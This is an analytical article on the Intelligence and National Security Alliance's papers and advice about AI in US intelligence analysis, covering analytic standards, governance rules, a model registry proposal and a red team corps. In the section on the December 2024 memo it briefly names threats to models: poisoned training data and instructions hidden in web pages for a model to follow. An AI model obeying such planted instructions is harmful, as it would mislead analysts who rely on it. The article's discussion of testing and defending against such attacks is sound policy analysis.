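# The Intelligence and National Security Alliance on artificial intelligence in intelligence analysis

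## INSA and its first papers on technology and analysts, to 2023

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) is a nonprofit trade association in Arlington, Virginia. It brings together US intelligence agencies, the companies that work for them, and universities. It also holds conferences and publishes short policy papers. The agencies form the Intelligence Community (IC), a group of 18 government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), one of the 18, coordinates the others.

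These agencies are interested in artificial intelligence largely because satellites, intercepts and the internet produce far more material than analysts can read, and software can sort, translate and summarize some of it. INSA has taken up the subject many times, but none of the papers on its *Publications* pages from October 2019 to May 2021, or on its lists for May 2022 to April 2023 and April 2023 to August 2025, is about AI in intelligence analysis. Anyone who wants INSA's position has to piece it together from event summaries, letters to government and papers on related subjects.

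### Who belongs to INSA and how it publishes

INSA had over 150 corporate members and several hundred individual members in 2013, according to its white paper *Emerging Science and Technologies*. Its annual report for 2023, *Building a Stronger Intelligence Community*, lists more than 160 corporate members. Thirty-two organizations joined that year, most of them small businesses. In a later submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, INSA said it represented more than 175 public and private organizations. Many members sell technology or services to the agencies that INSA advises.

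Members in good standing can apply to join a policy council or subcommittee. According to INSA's *Councils* page, these groups bring together people from government, industry and academia, who write white papers and op-eds and run podcasts and panels. The nine groups held 32 meetings in 2023. Their white papers that year covered offensive cyber operations, insider risk during company mergers, and working life inside secure facilities. None of the groups focused on AI. The closest was the Technology and Innovation Council, which gained an AI Subcommittee in May 2024 (Leung, 2024, *INSA Announces Launch of New AI Subcommittee*).

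INSA also has a charitable arm, the Intelligence and National Security Foundation (INSF), which awards scholarships and runs company-sponsored webinar series. At the end of a series, the foundation publishes a summary of what the few invited speakers said. INSA calls these summaries white papers, the same name it uses for council papers, which may draw on a year of interviews or a survey. Sponsorship is a less reliable way than sources to tell foundation work from council work, since the defense publisher Janes paid for a video that the Technology and Innovation Council made in December 2023. The video was about open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence from publicly or commercially available information.

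### What an all-source analyst does

An all-source analyst combines every kind of intelligence into a judgment for decision-makers. The best contemporary outside account of how AI might fit into that job is *The Analytic Edge*, a 2020 brief by Brian Katz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Katz drew on discussions with people from intelligence agencies, technology companies and research institutes, but he did not test any tools. The brief's funders included the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

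The analyst starts with "traffic", the queue of incoming intercepted communications, reports from human sources, diplomatic cables, sensor data and social media, and has to decide what to read. Katz thought software could rank the queue, flag anything the analyst had marked as critical, and recommend reports much as a shopping site recommends products. It could also summarize long reports and tag each with its time, place and people.

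The analyst then searches for material that was not in the queue. This is harder than an ordinary search, because the answer to a question like "what is this country's strategy?" is seldom in a single report. Katz suggested that analysts work with data scientists to identify the words and events that point to a strategy, and build chains of searches from them. To organize the results, analysts in 2020 were still copying them by hand into spreadsheets, databases and map files, which language software could fill in and update automatically.

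Analysts then make sense of the information by looking for patterns, such as who deals with whom in a smuggling network, and for changes from normal activity. A program trained to recognize normal activity can alert them to small departures they would otherwise miss.

From all this the analyst forms an "analytic line", the position the finished product will take, and tests it against other explanations and with colleagues in other agencies. Analysts tend to rely on a small set of classified sources they trust, and Katz's most interesting proposal is that a machine could show them the reports they had discounted. The analyst then writes for a policymaker, who wants to know what is happening and why, what effect it has, where it is heading and what it means for the United States.

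Katz judged AI most useful for the "what", somewhat useful for measuring impact, and weak on the "why". He expected the implications for US policy to remain the human analyst's strength. He was judging the tools of 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so his ranking is a poor guide to current systems' abilities. His other reason for moving analysts toward the "why" is less dated. He argued that with good open sources and commercial satellite imagery, any trained organization could soon analyze current events about as well as the IC, faster and for much less money.

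The obstacles Katz described were mostly practical. Only people with security clearances can label classified data for training. A model developed on public data may be hard to move onto a classified network. Managers often hold a post for two or three years and have little reason to spend that time on a tool that may fail. He thought the greatest barrier might be the analysts themselves, who regard their existing methods as the best in the world.

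### The analytic standards

Some of that attachment has the force of policy behind it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and grounded in all available sources. It also requires analysts to follow nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the methods by which they source, reason about and express their judgments:

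1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Separate the underlying information from the analyst's own assumptions and judgments.
4. Consider alternatives.
5. Show why the matter is relevant to the customer, and address its implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment has changed, or why it has stayed the same.
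8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

If a model raises its estimate of the chance of a coup from 40 to 70 percent in a week, and nobody can find out how it reached the new figure, the analyst cannot describe the quality of the information it relied on, separate its evidence from its assumptions, or explain the change. The forecast may well be accurate, but it would still fail most of the other requirements.

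This is the problem of explainability, the degree to which a person can learn why an AI system produced a given output. Weinbaum and Shanahan raised it in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2018, writing that the operators of a machine-learning "black box" might not be able to explain its solutions. Katz wrote that machine findings would be "untrustworthy and unusable" without transparency about the chain of evidence and about where and how AI was used.

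That verdict is too broad, because much depends on what the analyst takes from the machine. If an opaque search program finds a useful report, the analyst can read, judge and cite it, and how the program found it hardly matters. A forecast gives the analyst nothing comparable to read. Summaries fall in between, because an analyst can check what a summary contains against the originals, but can learn what it omits only by reading them in full.

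Directive 203 requires analysts to give sources, assumptions and reasons that other people can examine, and colleagues can question them about each one. Analysts can do this even if their judgment is opaque, because the directive does not require a record of their thinking. CSIS described analysis as partly an art, resting on intuition that people build up over years.

### Cloud computing, big data and insider threats, 2012 to 2022

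INSA's early technology papers came before most of the debate about AI in analysis and covered groundwork such as cloud computing. In March 2012 it released a report on cloud computing in the intelligence community, after a year of interviews by volunteers from government, industry and academia. Bob Gourley, who led the study, described the results in *INSA Report*. The report advised agencies to decide whether to use cloud computing case by case, according to the needs of the mission, and to choose the type of cloud according to the sensitivity of the data. It also advised them to count costs over a system's whole life instead of a single budget cycle. INSA found that a cloud could improve security if designers built security in from the start, and would "dramatically increase risk" if they did not. Gourley linked cloud computing to analysis because it was already making many of the agencies'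 "big data" capabilities possible.

The 2013 paper, also from the technology council, dealt more directly with analysts' work. It took five technology needs that ODNI had identified in 2008, including intelligence analysis, and proposed research for each. INSA started from the complaint that analysts had too much data, some of it deceptive. It also drew on Richards Heuer, who wrote a well-known CIA book on the psychology of analysis. Heuer argued that analysis is above all a mental process and that analysts spend little effort on improving how they think.

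For analysis, INSA recommended research on the whole path from raw signal to usable knowledge. It argued that existing work processed images and signals well but had barely attempted to turn them into something a person could read in context. INSA also wanted researchers to study how the human senses avoid overload. Most sensation never reaches consciousness; people notice alerts, such as a bee sting, and whatever they choose to attend to. Software for analysts might work the same way, alerting them to the unusual and letting them choose what else to examine. Third, INSA proposed finding ways to fuse very different types of data to follow and predict activity. This is close to what Katz described seven years later as sorting traffic and detecting anomalies, though in 2013 INSA used the terms of big data and cognitive science.

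INSA mainly advised the IC to keep funding basic research, coordinate it among agencies, work more with universities, and give companies reasons to invest for the long term, including better protection for their intellectual property. It cited Defense Department figures showing that, of $68.2 billion in research and development obligations in 2009, about 3 percent went to basic research and 90 percent to development. The IC does not publish its own figures, but INSA judged it likely that they followed the same pattern. INSA also ran a survey, which drew just over fifty responses from a pool that included its own members.

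In its next papers on data analytics, INSA turned to employees who might steal secrets or do harm. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, from April 2017, assumed that loyal employees do not turn overnight, so warning signs should appear along the way. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2017) took techniques from the report, including software that scores people on the language of their emails, tweets and forum posts. A year later, *An Assessment of Data Analytics Techniques for Insider Threat Programs* (2018) arranged the available methods in a framework for managers. It advised that the right choice depends, among other things, on how good and complete the data are, how clear the rules are, and how much risk the organization will accept. These considerations are also relevant to analysts' tools, though INSA was writing about staff monitoring.

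AI in the IC became a regular topic at INSA's events. Its March 2020 symposium was titled "Building an AI-powered Intelligence Community", according to Forcepoint's *Use of AI for Cyber Security in the Intelligence Community* (2020). That May, the IC's chief data officer joined a panel held by Defense One and INSA on the AI skills the workforce needed (Defense One, 2020). At another of their joint panels, Defense One's *The Human Machine Team and The Trust Variable*, speakers from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discussed how a lack of transparency can inhibit trust. More than 300 people attended INSA's 2022 spring symposium on big data and AI, according to its *2022 Spring Symposium Looks to Future of AI & Big Data* (2022).

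The foundation had begun its yearly series on the IC workforce. INSF's *The Future of the IC Workforce* (2021), which the contractor Avantus Federal sponsored, was mainly about remote work after the pandemic. It raised AI in discussing open-source material, which people can work on at home because it is unclassified, but there is so much of it that they need software to sort it. Marie Falkowski, a digital innovation chief at the CIA, expected AI to help with collection, reporting, translation and transcription. INSF suggested that new hires build such tools on unclassified systems while waiting for clearances, for later transfer to classified systems. Katz had listed this transfer as an obstacle a year before, and INSF did not explain how agencies would manage it.

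The next paper in the series, again sponsored by Avantus, came out in December 2022. According to Leung's summary in *INSF Position Paper* (2022), its main finding was that OSINT should be the IC's intelligence source "of first resort". Some of this came from webinars recapped in INSA's *Program Recordings and Recaps* (2022). At the first webinar, Patrice Tibbs, the CIA's chief of community open source, said that cultural barriers kept the agencies from making full use of open material. The paper discussed AI briefly and skeptically. Jose Rascon, of the news site MeriTalk, quoted its warning that AI and machine learning "will not help unless the workforce can adequately apply them".

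The IC's open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026, published by ODNI, is titled *The INT of First Resort*. INSF's use of the same phrase is weak evidence that it influenced the strategy, particularly since an official in charge of open-source work had spoken at the foundation's webinar and the phrase may have come from the IC.

### "Gaining Information Advantage", November 2023

AI got a finding of its own in the following year's paper, INSF's *Future of the IC Workforce* (2023), with the subtitle *Gaining Information Advantage*. The sponsor was QinetiQ US, a defense and intelligence contractor, and Lindy Kyzer of the job site ClearanceJobs moderated all three webinars:

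| Webinar | Speakers |
|---|---|
| The workforce, May 15 | Scott Coltson, DIA; Christine Parker, NSA; Pamela Hardy, QinetiQ US |
| Alliances and partnerships, August 14 | David Cattler, NATO; Major General Michelle McGuinness, Australian Army, serving at DIA |
| Tradecraft and data, October 13 | Randy Nixon, CIA; Corey Vitello, Roku |

The other four findings concern pay and training, recruiting, personal relationships between allies, and information sharing, but parts of them touch on analysis. Coltson said that DIA used to look for people who knew a foreign language and culture deeply, and now also wants people who can handle and visualize data. INSF recommended placing open-source analysts in different mission areas so that what they find does not stay in one office. It also said that more use of open sources makes sharing with allies more flexible.

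The fifth finding is that AI has brought about an OSINT "renaissance". According to INSF, AI and machine learning have revolutionized open-source work in government and business by processing enormous volumes of material, which frees people for complex and nuanced analysis. INSF maintained that AI does not replace the analyst and is best when "augmenting human talent".

All 18 of the paper's footnotes quote webinar speakers. The three that support the AI finding quote Nixon, who ran the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, the office that was using the technology. His evidence for the renaissance was a new AI tool. He said that his office collected more than its customers could read, and that this had been its greatest weakness "up until a week and a half ago". The claim of a revolution in government and business therefore rests on one official's account of a tool that had been running for about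 ten days.

The evidence that AI frees analysts for harder work is even weaker, because Nixon was talking about the future. He was "really looking forward" to handing over the slow, simple tasks, and his staff would then check the machine's work and add the deeper thinking. INSF supported its claim that AI will not replace analysts with a saying Nixon had come across, that AI will not take your job but somebody who knows how to use AI will. The saying gives analysts a reason to learn the tools, but it also implies that some of them will lose their jobs, so it does not fully support INSF's claim.

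None of this makes the argument wrong. Katz made much the same case in 2020, that machines could take over the sorting and give analysts more time to think, but he also described the obstacles, which INSF left out. Its AI finding includes no error rate, no comparison of analysts with and without the tool, and no mention of explainability or the analytic standards. The plan to check the machine's work also needed more explanation. If there was too much material for anyone to read, the staff can't read it all to find what the tool missed, so they will check only what it showed them.

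Nixon was more specific about access and purchasing in remarks that appear in INSA's *Open Source* (2023) but not in the paper. His main difficulty was reaching users outside the 18 agencies, such as law enforcement, who are not on CIA systems. He wanted better identity management to give them access. He also described Digital Hammer, a program in which the CIA posts unclassified problems and companies answer with short papers. He said it could shorten contracting to 60 to 90 days.

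INSF made one recommendation on AI itself, that the agencies prioritize training their staff to "use, understand, and manipulate" the tools. It proposed no test that a tool should pass before analysts rely on it.

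## The 2024 advice on skills and rules for AI

INSA launched the Technology and Innovation Council's AI Subcommittee on May 30, 2024. Its first chair was Chitra Sivanandam, the founder of the company Living Dino. According to INSA's *AI Subcommittee* (2024) page, the group is open to INSA members and to government and military staff with experience in the field. INSA expected the group to meet four to six times a year.

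The subcommittee's four priorities were using AI safely in the IC, evaluating the opportunities and risks for the agencies' missions, preparing an "AI-ready" workforce, and considering what models, data and infrastructure the agencies will need. The second priority covers intelligence analysis, though the list does not name it. Two publications from later that year deal with the workforce and government rules. The foundation produced one, and all ten of INSA's policy councils contributed to the other.

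### The workforce paper, October 2024

The foundation's yearly workforce paper came out on October 30. INSF (2024) based it on three webinars held that September, with sponsorship from ClearanceJobs and GDIT, a technology contractor. A GDIT vice president spoke at the first webinar, and Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs moderated all three, as she had the year before.

The first of the paper's four main findings is that agencies should hire people for their skills and reform their contracts so that people from nontraditional backgrounds can join. INSF presented this as a way to help fill more than 500,000 cybersecurity vacancies across the United States. The second is that agencies should work with high schools and universities to interest students in science and technology early. INSF also wanted people to move more easily between government and companies, and agencies to keep retraining their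 staff in technical subjects, communication, critical thinking and teamwork.

None of the four findings mentions AI. The Hayden Center (2024) at George Mason University advertised the second webinar as covering "new technologies and tradecraft", but INSA's recap mentions only training in emerging technologies generally. Kimberly King, who manages the career service for analysts at DIA, discussed that training along with internships and a new pay model. The other guest, John Sherman of Texas A&M University, wanted students to learn to write clearly for decision-makers. At the third webinar, two White House budget officials discussed federal hiring. INSF had recommended in 2023 that agencies train their staff to use AI tools, and its 2024 findings added only the general advice to retrain.

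### The transition memo, December 2024

INSA (2024) released *Building a Secure Tomorrow*, a six-page memo, on December 17. It advised the incoming Trump administration on what to do for the IC in its first 100 days. Most of the memo's nine topics concern security clearances, secure buildings, cybersecurity and contracting, but three bear on AI in analysis.

INSA wanted training modules that would give current staff "foundational and intermediate knowledge" of AI and teach them to think critically about automation, working in teams with machines, bias and malicious content. An agency would have to write these courses, give analysts time to take them, and revise the material as the tools changed. INSA did not specify how an agency would find out whether the training had worked, or who should take which module. An analyst who uses a model to summarize reports needs to recognize a bad summary,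 which is a different skill from the one a manager needs to buy the model.

INSA recommended that the administration review the existing OSINT strategies of ODNI and the agencies and build on them with AI tools. It also wanted the agencies to address the difficulty of storing and using material across separate networks. INSA said social media and similar sources offer "a wealth of verifiable data", which could help confirm where targets and forces are. It did not explain how analysts should verify this data. A video of a convoy may be old or fake, so a tool that finds thousands of videos gives analysts more to check.

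INSA mainly asked for AI rules "tailored specifically to Title 50 operational use cases". Title 50 is the part of US law that governs most intelligence activities. The rules would include enforceable requirements for high-quality training data, model security and testing, with human oversight throughout.

To meet a requirement on training data, an agency would at least have to know where the data came from and whether they resemble the material it will use the model on. It can know this for a model it trains itself, but it does not collect the data for a commercial model and may never see them. INSA did not specify whether the rules should exclude commercial models or accept the supplier's description of the data.

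Model security covers several threats that call for different defenses. Someone might steal the model or plant false material in its training data. An adversary could also hide instructions in a web page for the model to read and follow, which is a particular danger in open-source work. INSA did not say which of these threats the rules should cover.

To test an AI tool, an agency needs realistic tasks, correct answers to compare the results with, a limit on how many errors it will accept, and testers who did not build the tool. INSA called for "rigorous testing protocols" but did not set a passing standard or say whether agencies should retest when a supplier updates the model.

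INSA called human oversight "critical" but did not define it. An agency would have to decide who reviews which outputs, when, and how much time they get, because a person who approves 200 summaries a day can't check them very closely. INSA also did not say who would enforce any of these requirements.

### The rules that already existed

In its short memo, INSA did not mention that the government had already dealt with several of these questions. It wrote instead that the government had "few codified principles" for AI, and that this was one reason the country was falling behind its adversaries.

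The IC published six AI principles in July 2020, during the first Trump administration, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). The IC's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* concern obeying the law, accountability, objectivity, human judgment, security and the use of good science. They are general norms and do not override existing laws or policies.

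The accompanying guide, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mostly of questions for people who buy, build or use AI. For analysis, staff should consider whether a tool is explainable enough to comply with Directive 203, how they will mark its outputs as AI-generated, and how they would answer a reader who asks "How do you know this?" The guide has a few firm requirements, such as testing every system for accuracy before deployment, but ODNI described it as "not a checklist". INSA could fairly have complained that much of it was unenforceable.

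That complaint would have been harder to make after October 24, 2024, when President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, less than eight weeks before INSA's memo. In it, the White House (2024) gave the intelligence agencies 120 days to identify ways of training their staff in AI. It also told them to review their policies and take account of "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools". The same day, the White House issued more detailed, binding rules for the agencies in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

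Two of these rules apply directly to analysis. Agencies may not issue reports or analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they give readers sufficient warning. The White House also presumed that using AI as the only means of producing and distributing finished intelligence is "high-impact", which requires minimum safeguards. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following these safeguards, and that deadline fell within the 100 days INSA was writing about.

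The two frameworks already covered much of what INSA requested:

| INSA's request | IC ethics framework, 2020 | White House framework, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Questions on whether the data are complete, relevant and representative | For high-impact uses, agencies must assess the data, or get a description from the supplier if they cannot see them |
| Model security | Questions on whether anyone tested the software and the model for threats | Agencies must cover cybersecurity directives in their data policies |
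| Testing | Accuracy tests for every system before deployment | For high-impact uses, realistic tests, regular monitoring and, where practicable, an independent evaluation |
| Human oversight | Questions on who is accountable and when that person should step in | For high-impact uses, clear human accountability and steps to prevent overreliance on AI |
| Staff training | Sufficient training for everyone involved | Standard training for developers, users, supervisors and readers of AI output |

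An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase certain risks or impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Director of National Intelligence had to publish a yearly count of waivers for the IC.

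INSA's claim about principles was therefore wrong, but the rules did have a gap. Both provisions on analysis apply only when AI does all the analysis. If an analyst edits a machine's draft, the product arguably no longer rests "solely" on AI, and the reader need not get a warning. Such a use could still count as high-impact, but only if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks. Most analysts are likely to use AI as a helper, so much of their everyday work would fall outside the safeguards.

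INSA also had a point about timing, since the White House itself called the October rules the "first-ever guidance" on governing AI in national security missions. The rules also applied to military, immigration and personnel decisions, and nobody had tailored them to Title 50. INSA could have asked the new administration to extend them to AI-assisted analysis. Instead, it requested a framework as if none existed and did not say whether to keep the October one.

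### Two fuller studies of AI and tradecraft

INSA wrote that AI in the IC differs from AI elsewhere in national security because intelligence quality and tradecraft standards are "paramount". It did not mention Directive 203 or explain how a tool could meet those standards. Gerald McMahon, a government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, had tried to explain this six months earlier in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). He chose two of the nine standards, on separating information from assumptions and judgments and on considering alternatives, and turned them into criteria for testing a generative AI tool. He did not report any test results.

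McMahon's example is a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarizes this as driving "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. He wanted the tool to list what the team saw, with citations, and only then suggest that the driver may have been trying to escape surveillance, citing a source on what such behavior looks like. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why that alternative is weaker.

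McMahon thought tools might well be able to do this. He was more concerned about who owns the resulting analysis, since research on office workers had found that some let AI replace their own judgment. He proposed adding a passage to the directive that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their "own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The passage would not cover software that only sorts or processes data, because analysts often can't tell where in the process it was used.

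The proposed wording makes clear who is responsible, but it would be hard to apply. Once analysts have read a machine's conclusion, neither they nor their managers can easily tell how independent the analysts' judgment is. It would help if analysts wrote down their initial view before consulting the tool. McMahon's other proposals might lead to more practical steps like this one. He wanted a permanent working group on AI and the analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how agencies will use AI in analysis and another works out how that could lead to an intelligence failure.

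The second study came out that September from two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) draws on two simultaneous workshops in Washington and Canberra. The two institutes thought the agencies were too cautious because managers had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow uses such as summarizing documents. SCSP and ASPI accepted that the worries behind this were "well-founded at present" but argued that agencies should plan for the models of three to five years later. They were right to expect rapid progress, and their account of how poorly models reason is now out of date.

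The 2024 recommendations were that agencies budget for several model updates a year, start automating parts of analysts' work, and form teams of people and machines, with new tradecraft standards for those teams. They also included better training and incentives, and a joint plan for the two countries. Some of the company representatives went further and suggested that agencies could remove layers of management review if AI checks sourcing and logic. The intelligence officers were warier because analysts become experts partly by reading only loosely relevant material, which a very precise filter would remove.

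The workshops also produced an argument against relying on training, INSA's main advice on the workforce. Agencies had often introduced new software with a little training and not much else, which left analysts with "tool fatigue". According to SCSP, the real problem was often that the tool did not suit the work. INSA recommended new tools as well as training, but did not mention fitting the tools to analysts' work.

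SCSP and ASPI suggested treating an AI model that nobody can fully explain as a source. Analysts already judge human sources by their track record, and they could do the same for a model, while spot-checking its inputs and looking for other evidence that supports its findings. This would be practical, but it does not fit well with the advice to update models several times a year. A new version may make different mistakes, so the previous version's record is only a rough guide.

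### Checking an AI summary of conflicting reports

The difference between these approaches is easier to see in an invented case. Suppose an analyst gives a model three reports on whether a foreign brigade has moved to a border:

- A human source with a good record reports on May 4 that, according to a colleague, the brigade has moved.
- A local news article on May 5 makes the same claim and cites an unnamed officer.
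- A satellite image from May 2 shows the brigade's vehicles at their base.

In the model's summary, most reporting indicates the brigade has probably moved, although imagery suggests otherwise. The summary reads well but doesn't meet the standard on sourcing. "Most reporting" means two reports, and both may come from the same person. The summary also leaves out that the human source was passing on what somebody else told him.

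It also handles uncertainty poorly, because the analyst can't tell whether "probably" reflects the source's good record, a count of the reports or a word in the news article. The dates are missing too, and they matter because the brigade could have left after May 2, which would make all three reports correct.

A better summary would give each report's origin and date, note that the first two may not be independent, and point out that the image is older. It would leave the judgment of "probably" to the analyst, who can then explain it and ask for a new image. McMahon suggested a prompt that would help, with instructions to the tool to distinguish the information it was given from its own assumptions and judgments.

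The analyst can check a summary of three reports against the originals in a few minutes. For a summary of 300, the spot checks that SCSP and ASPI proposed would reveal a mistake that the model makes often, but would probably miss a single omission. An analyst who reads 30 of the reports at random has only a one in ten chance of finding the one important report that the model left out.

INSA's call for human oversight would not clearly rule out the first summary, because a person read it. The White House's warning rule would not apply if the analyst used the summary as one input among several. Directive 203 would still apply, and the analyst would have to go back to the original reports to meet it.

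## The 2025 papers on model records, testing and insider risk

In early 2025 the new Trump administration asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, which gave INSA's AI Subcommittee a chance to be more specific than the transition memo had been. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) invited suggestions on almost any AI topic, including the explainability of model outputs. Responses were due by March 15 and could be up to 15 pages long.

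INSA's *AI Action Plan Input* makes five recommendations, which cover an inventory of AI models, skills and training, and partnerships between government and companies. The AI subcommittee wrote it, according to INSA's *AI Subcommittee Submits Recommendations for AI Action Plan* (2025). The paper does not mention intelligence analysts, explainability or the analytic standards. It still matters to analysts because Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality of their methods, and they can hardly do that for a model without a record of its training data and test results.

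### A registry of AI models

INSA thought agencies and companies were poor at recording and sharing which AI tools they had. It proposed a national registry based on model cards, standard documents that record what a model is for, what data its developers used, and how it performs.

The registry would be federated, with several bodies keeping their own records under shared standards. INSA suggested medical research facilities for health care models, Defense Department testbeds for defense models, and the National Science Foundation's AI institutes for civil infrastructure. It did not suggest a body for intelligence models.

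Each body would require a standard software interface, an ethical risk assessment, and a record of where the training data came from. INSA wanted to keep the data records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter without detection.

Suppose a small company has built a model that summarizes foreign news. In this invented case, it would go through the registry as follows:

1. The company fills in the model card. It trained the model on licensed news articles, and in its own tests the summaries left out a main point in 6 percent of Arabic articles and 15 percent of Persian ones.
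2. It records the source of the articles on the ledger and adds the risk assessment.
3. The body in charge accepts the record and publishes it to approved users.
4. An intelligence agency looking for a summarizing tool finds the record. Its managers decide to use the model for Arabic only and to run their own tests on Persian.
5. The company updates the model, and has to test it again and revise the card. Otherwise the agency will be relying on figures for an older version.

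This works only if the company tested its model properly and reported the results honestly. The ledger can show that somebody changed an entry, but it can't correct one that was false from the start. INSA did not say who would check the cards or how soon a company must revise them.

To encourage companies to take part, INSA suggested rewarding those whose model cards are 90 percent complete and whose models have the standard interface. These companies could get faster reviews when they apply for federal small-business research grants. Defense contractors might get priority in bidding for work on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a military program to link sensors and commanders across the services.

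INSA did not define "complete", and a simple count of filled sections would be a poor measure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) lists 11 categories of information that recur in model cards, including training data, limitations and safety evaluation. If each counted equally, a company could leave out all information about its training data and still score 91 percent.

Developers do tend to leave out the harder parts of a model's record. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to generate standard records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The fields that the record format requires were always full, but information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use, which an analyst would need most, was often thin or missing. INSA could have improved its proposal by making a few of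 these fields compulsory and having somebody check a sample of the answers.

### What would change for classified models

INSA did not discuss classified models. If the agency in the example trained the news model further on intercepted communications, the original card could stay public, but the new one would have to describe the intercepts. That description could reveal whose communications the agency can read, and even the model's purpose might reveal a target. The new card would have to stay on a classified network, open only to people with the right clearance and a reason to see it.

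A federated registry could accommodate this better than a single database, because the IC could run its own part and link its records to the public ones. But some benefits would be lost. Another agency might build its own model because it never learned that this one exists. The company might not find out how its model performs on classified reports, so it could not fix the errors. INSA wanted to share records with "vetted private industry entities" but did not say what the vetting would involve.

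### Skills, training centers and a red team corps

INSA proposed a national map of the workforce's AI skills, from basic programming to advanced work on attacking and defending models. Software would find experts by searching patents, academic citations, degrees and collaborations between companies. It would also find influential advocates of AI by searching conference proceedings and policy papers.

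INSA also proposed a "risk propensity index" to find people and companies that take risks. It would calculate the index from start-ups, grant proposals and defense innovation projects, and model it on the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions that helps managers at the defense research agency DARPA decide whether a proposed project is worth its risks. The questions do not measure a person's appetite for risk, and INSA did not explain how to turn them into a score or who would use the score.

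The map would also miss many of the people INSA represents, because analysts who work on classified material publish little and file few patents. Someone who is very good at finding mistakes in a machine's summary would probably not appear on the map.

INSA's training centers, or "AI MakerSpaces", would be near universities and have robotics labs and quantum computers. Students would also do online exercises with public data, such as census and climate records. INSA suggested school and college teams might improve wildfire forecasts or find ways to protect supply chains. None of its examples involves judging sources or dealing with deception, though a teacher could easily add an exercise with conflicting news reports.

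The third part of the response is a network of consortia, in which companies, agencies and universities would set research priorities together. The consortia would run "sandboxes", isolated environments for trying out AI on synthetic data and samples of operational data. They would also publish test results, keep a list of vetted experts and provide lawyers to help with patent applications. Companies could develop products with federal money and sell them commercially, while the government kept the right to use them for its own purposes.

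In the consortium section, INSA also proposed a national red team corps to test critical AI systems twice a year by attacking them as an adversary would. A defense team might attack a military decision tool with electronic warfare tactics seen in Ukraine, and a civilian team might test a hospital staffing model on an imaginary pandemic. INSA also wanted to pay outsiders for finding flaws, as the Defense Department did in its "Hack the Pentagon" program.

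This is more useful than the memo's call for "rigorous testing protocols", because it includes a group of testers and a schedule. But a model that resists every attack may still leave an important report out of a summary, so an agency would also need ordinary accuracy tests. Two tests a year would be too few if the agency followed SCSP and ASPI's advice to update its models several times a year. Only people with clearances could test a classified system, which rules out most of the outsiders.

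### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has no model registry and does not mention model cards. Some of its other measures resemble INSA's ideas:

| INSA's proposal | Nearest measure in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Federated model registry | A catalog in which agencies can see one another's uses of AI |
| Rewards for 90 percent complete model cards | None |
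| National skills map and risk index | Skill frameworks for the trades that build AI infrastructure, and a Defense Department review of the AI skills it needs |
| Training centers | AI teaching at senior military colleges, and language models and training for federal staff who could benefit |
| Consortium network | Meetings of the NIST AI Consortium to develop ways of measuring AI |
| Red team corps, with tests twice a year | A hackathon for academics to test AI systems, and meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year |

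The Plan and INSA's response both cover testing, skills and partnerships, but their methods mostly differ. INSA's response did not include the measures in the Plan that matter most to analysts. The White House told ODNI to publish an IC standard on AI assurance, which is fairly close to the rules INSA had requested in December. It also wanted agencies to adopt classified computing for AI and called for research into why models produce the outputs they do.

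Even the similarities are weak evidence that INSA influenced the Plan. NITRD (2025), the federal office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them, and the request had listed education, technical standards and national security as topics, so many respondents were bound to suggest more training and testing. The lack of any credit to INSA doesn't show that it had no influence, because the National Science Foundation had told respondents that the government might reuse their ideas "without attribution".

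Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite large studies of public comments that found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what final rules contained. Dinesh, in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, saw more influence, finding that the Plan included very specific requests from AI companies, such as Meta's proposal for a nationwide water permit for data centers. He also argued that the law requires agencies to consider comments, but that requirement applies to proposed regulations, and the Plan was not one.

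Dinesh's other argument is better, since a detailed and unusual idea is less likely to appear twice by chance. But the Plan contains none of INSA's most distinctive ideas, which were the 90 percent reward, the blockchain records, the risk index and the red team corps.

### Who would gain from the consortia

INSA suggested that "organizations such as INSA" could lead the collaboration and help decide research priorities. INSA's members would then influence what the government funds, and might also receive the grants, contracts, patent help and tax credits. This is not unusual. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) assumed that every respondent to the request was trying to move policy toward its own "values or commercial interests". INSA was also open about its proposed role and its membership.

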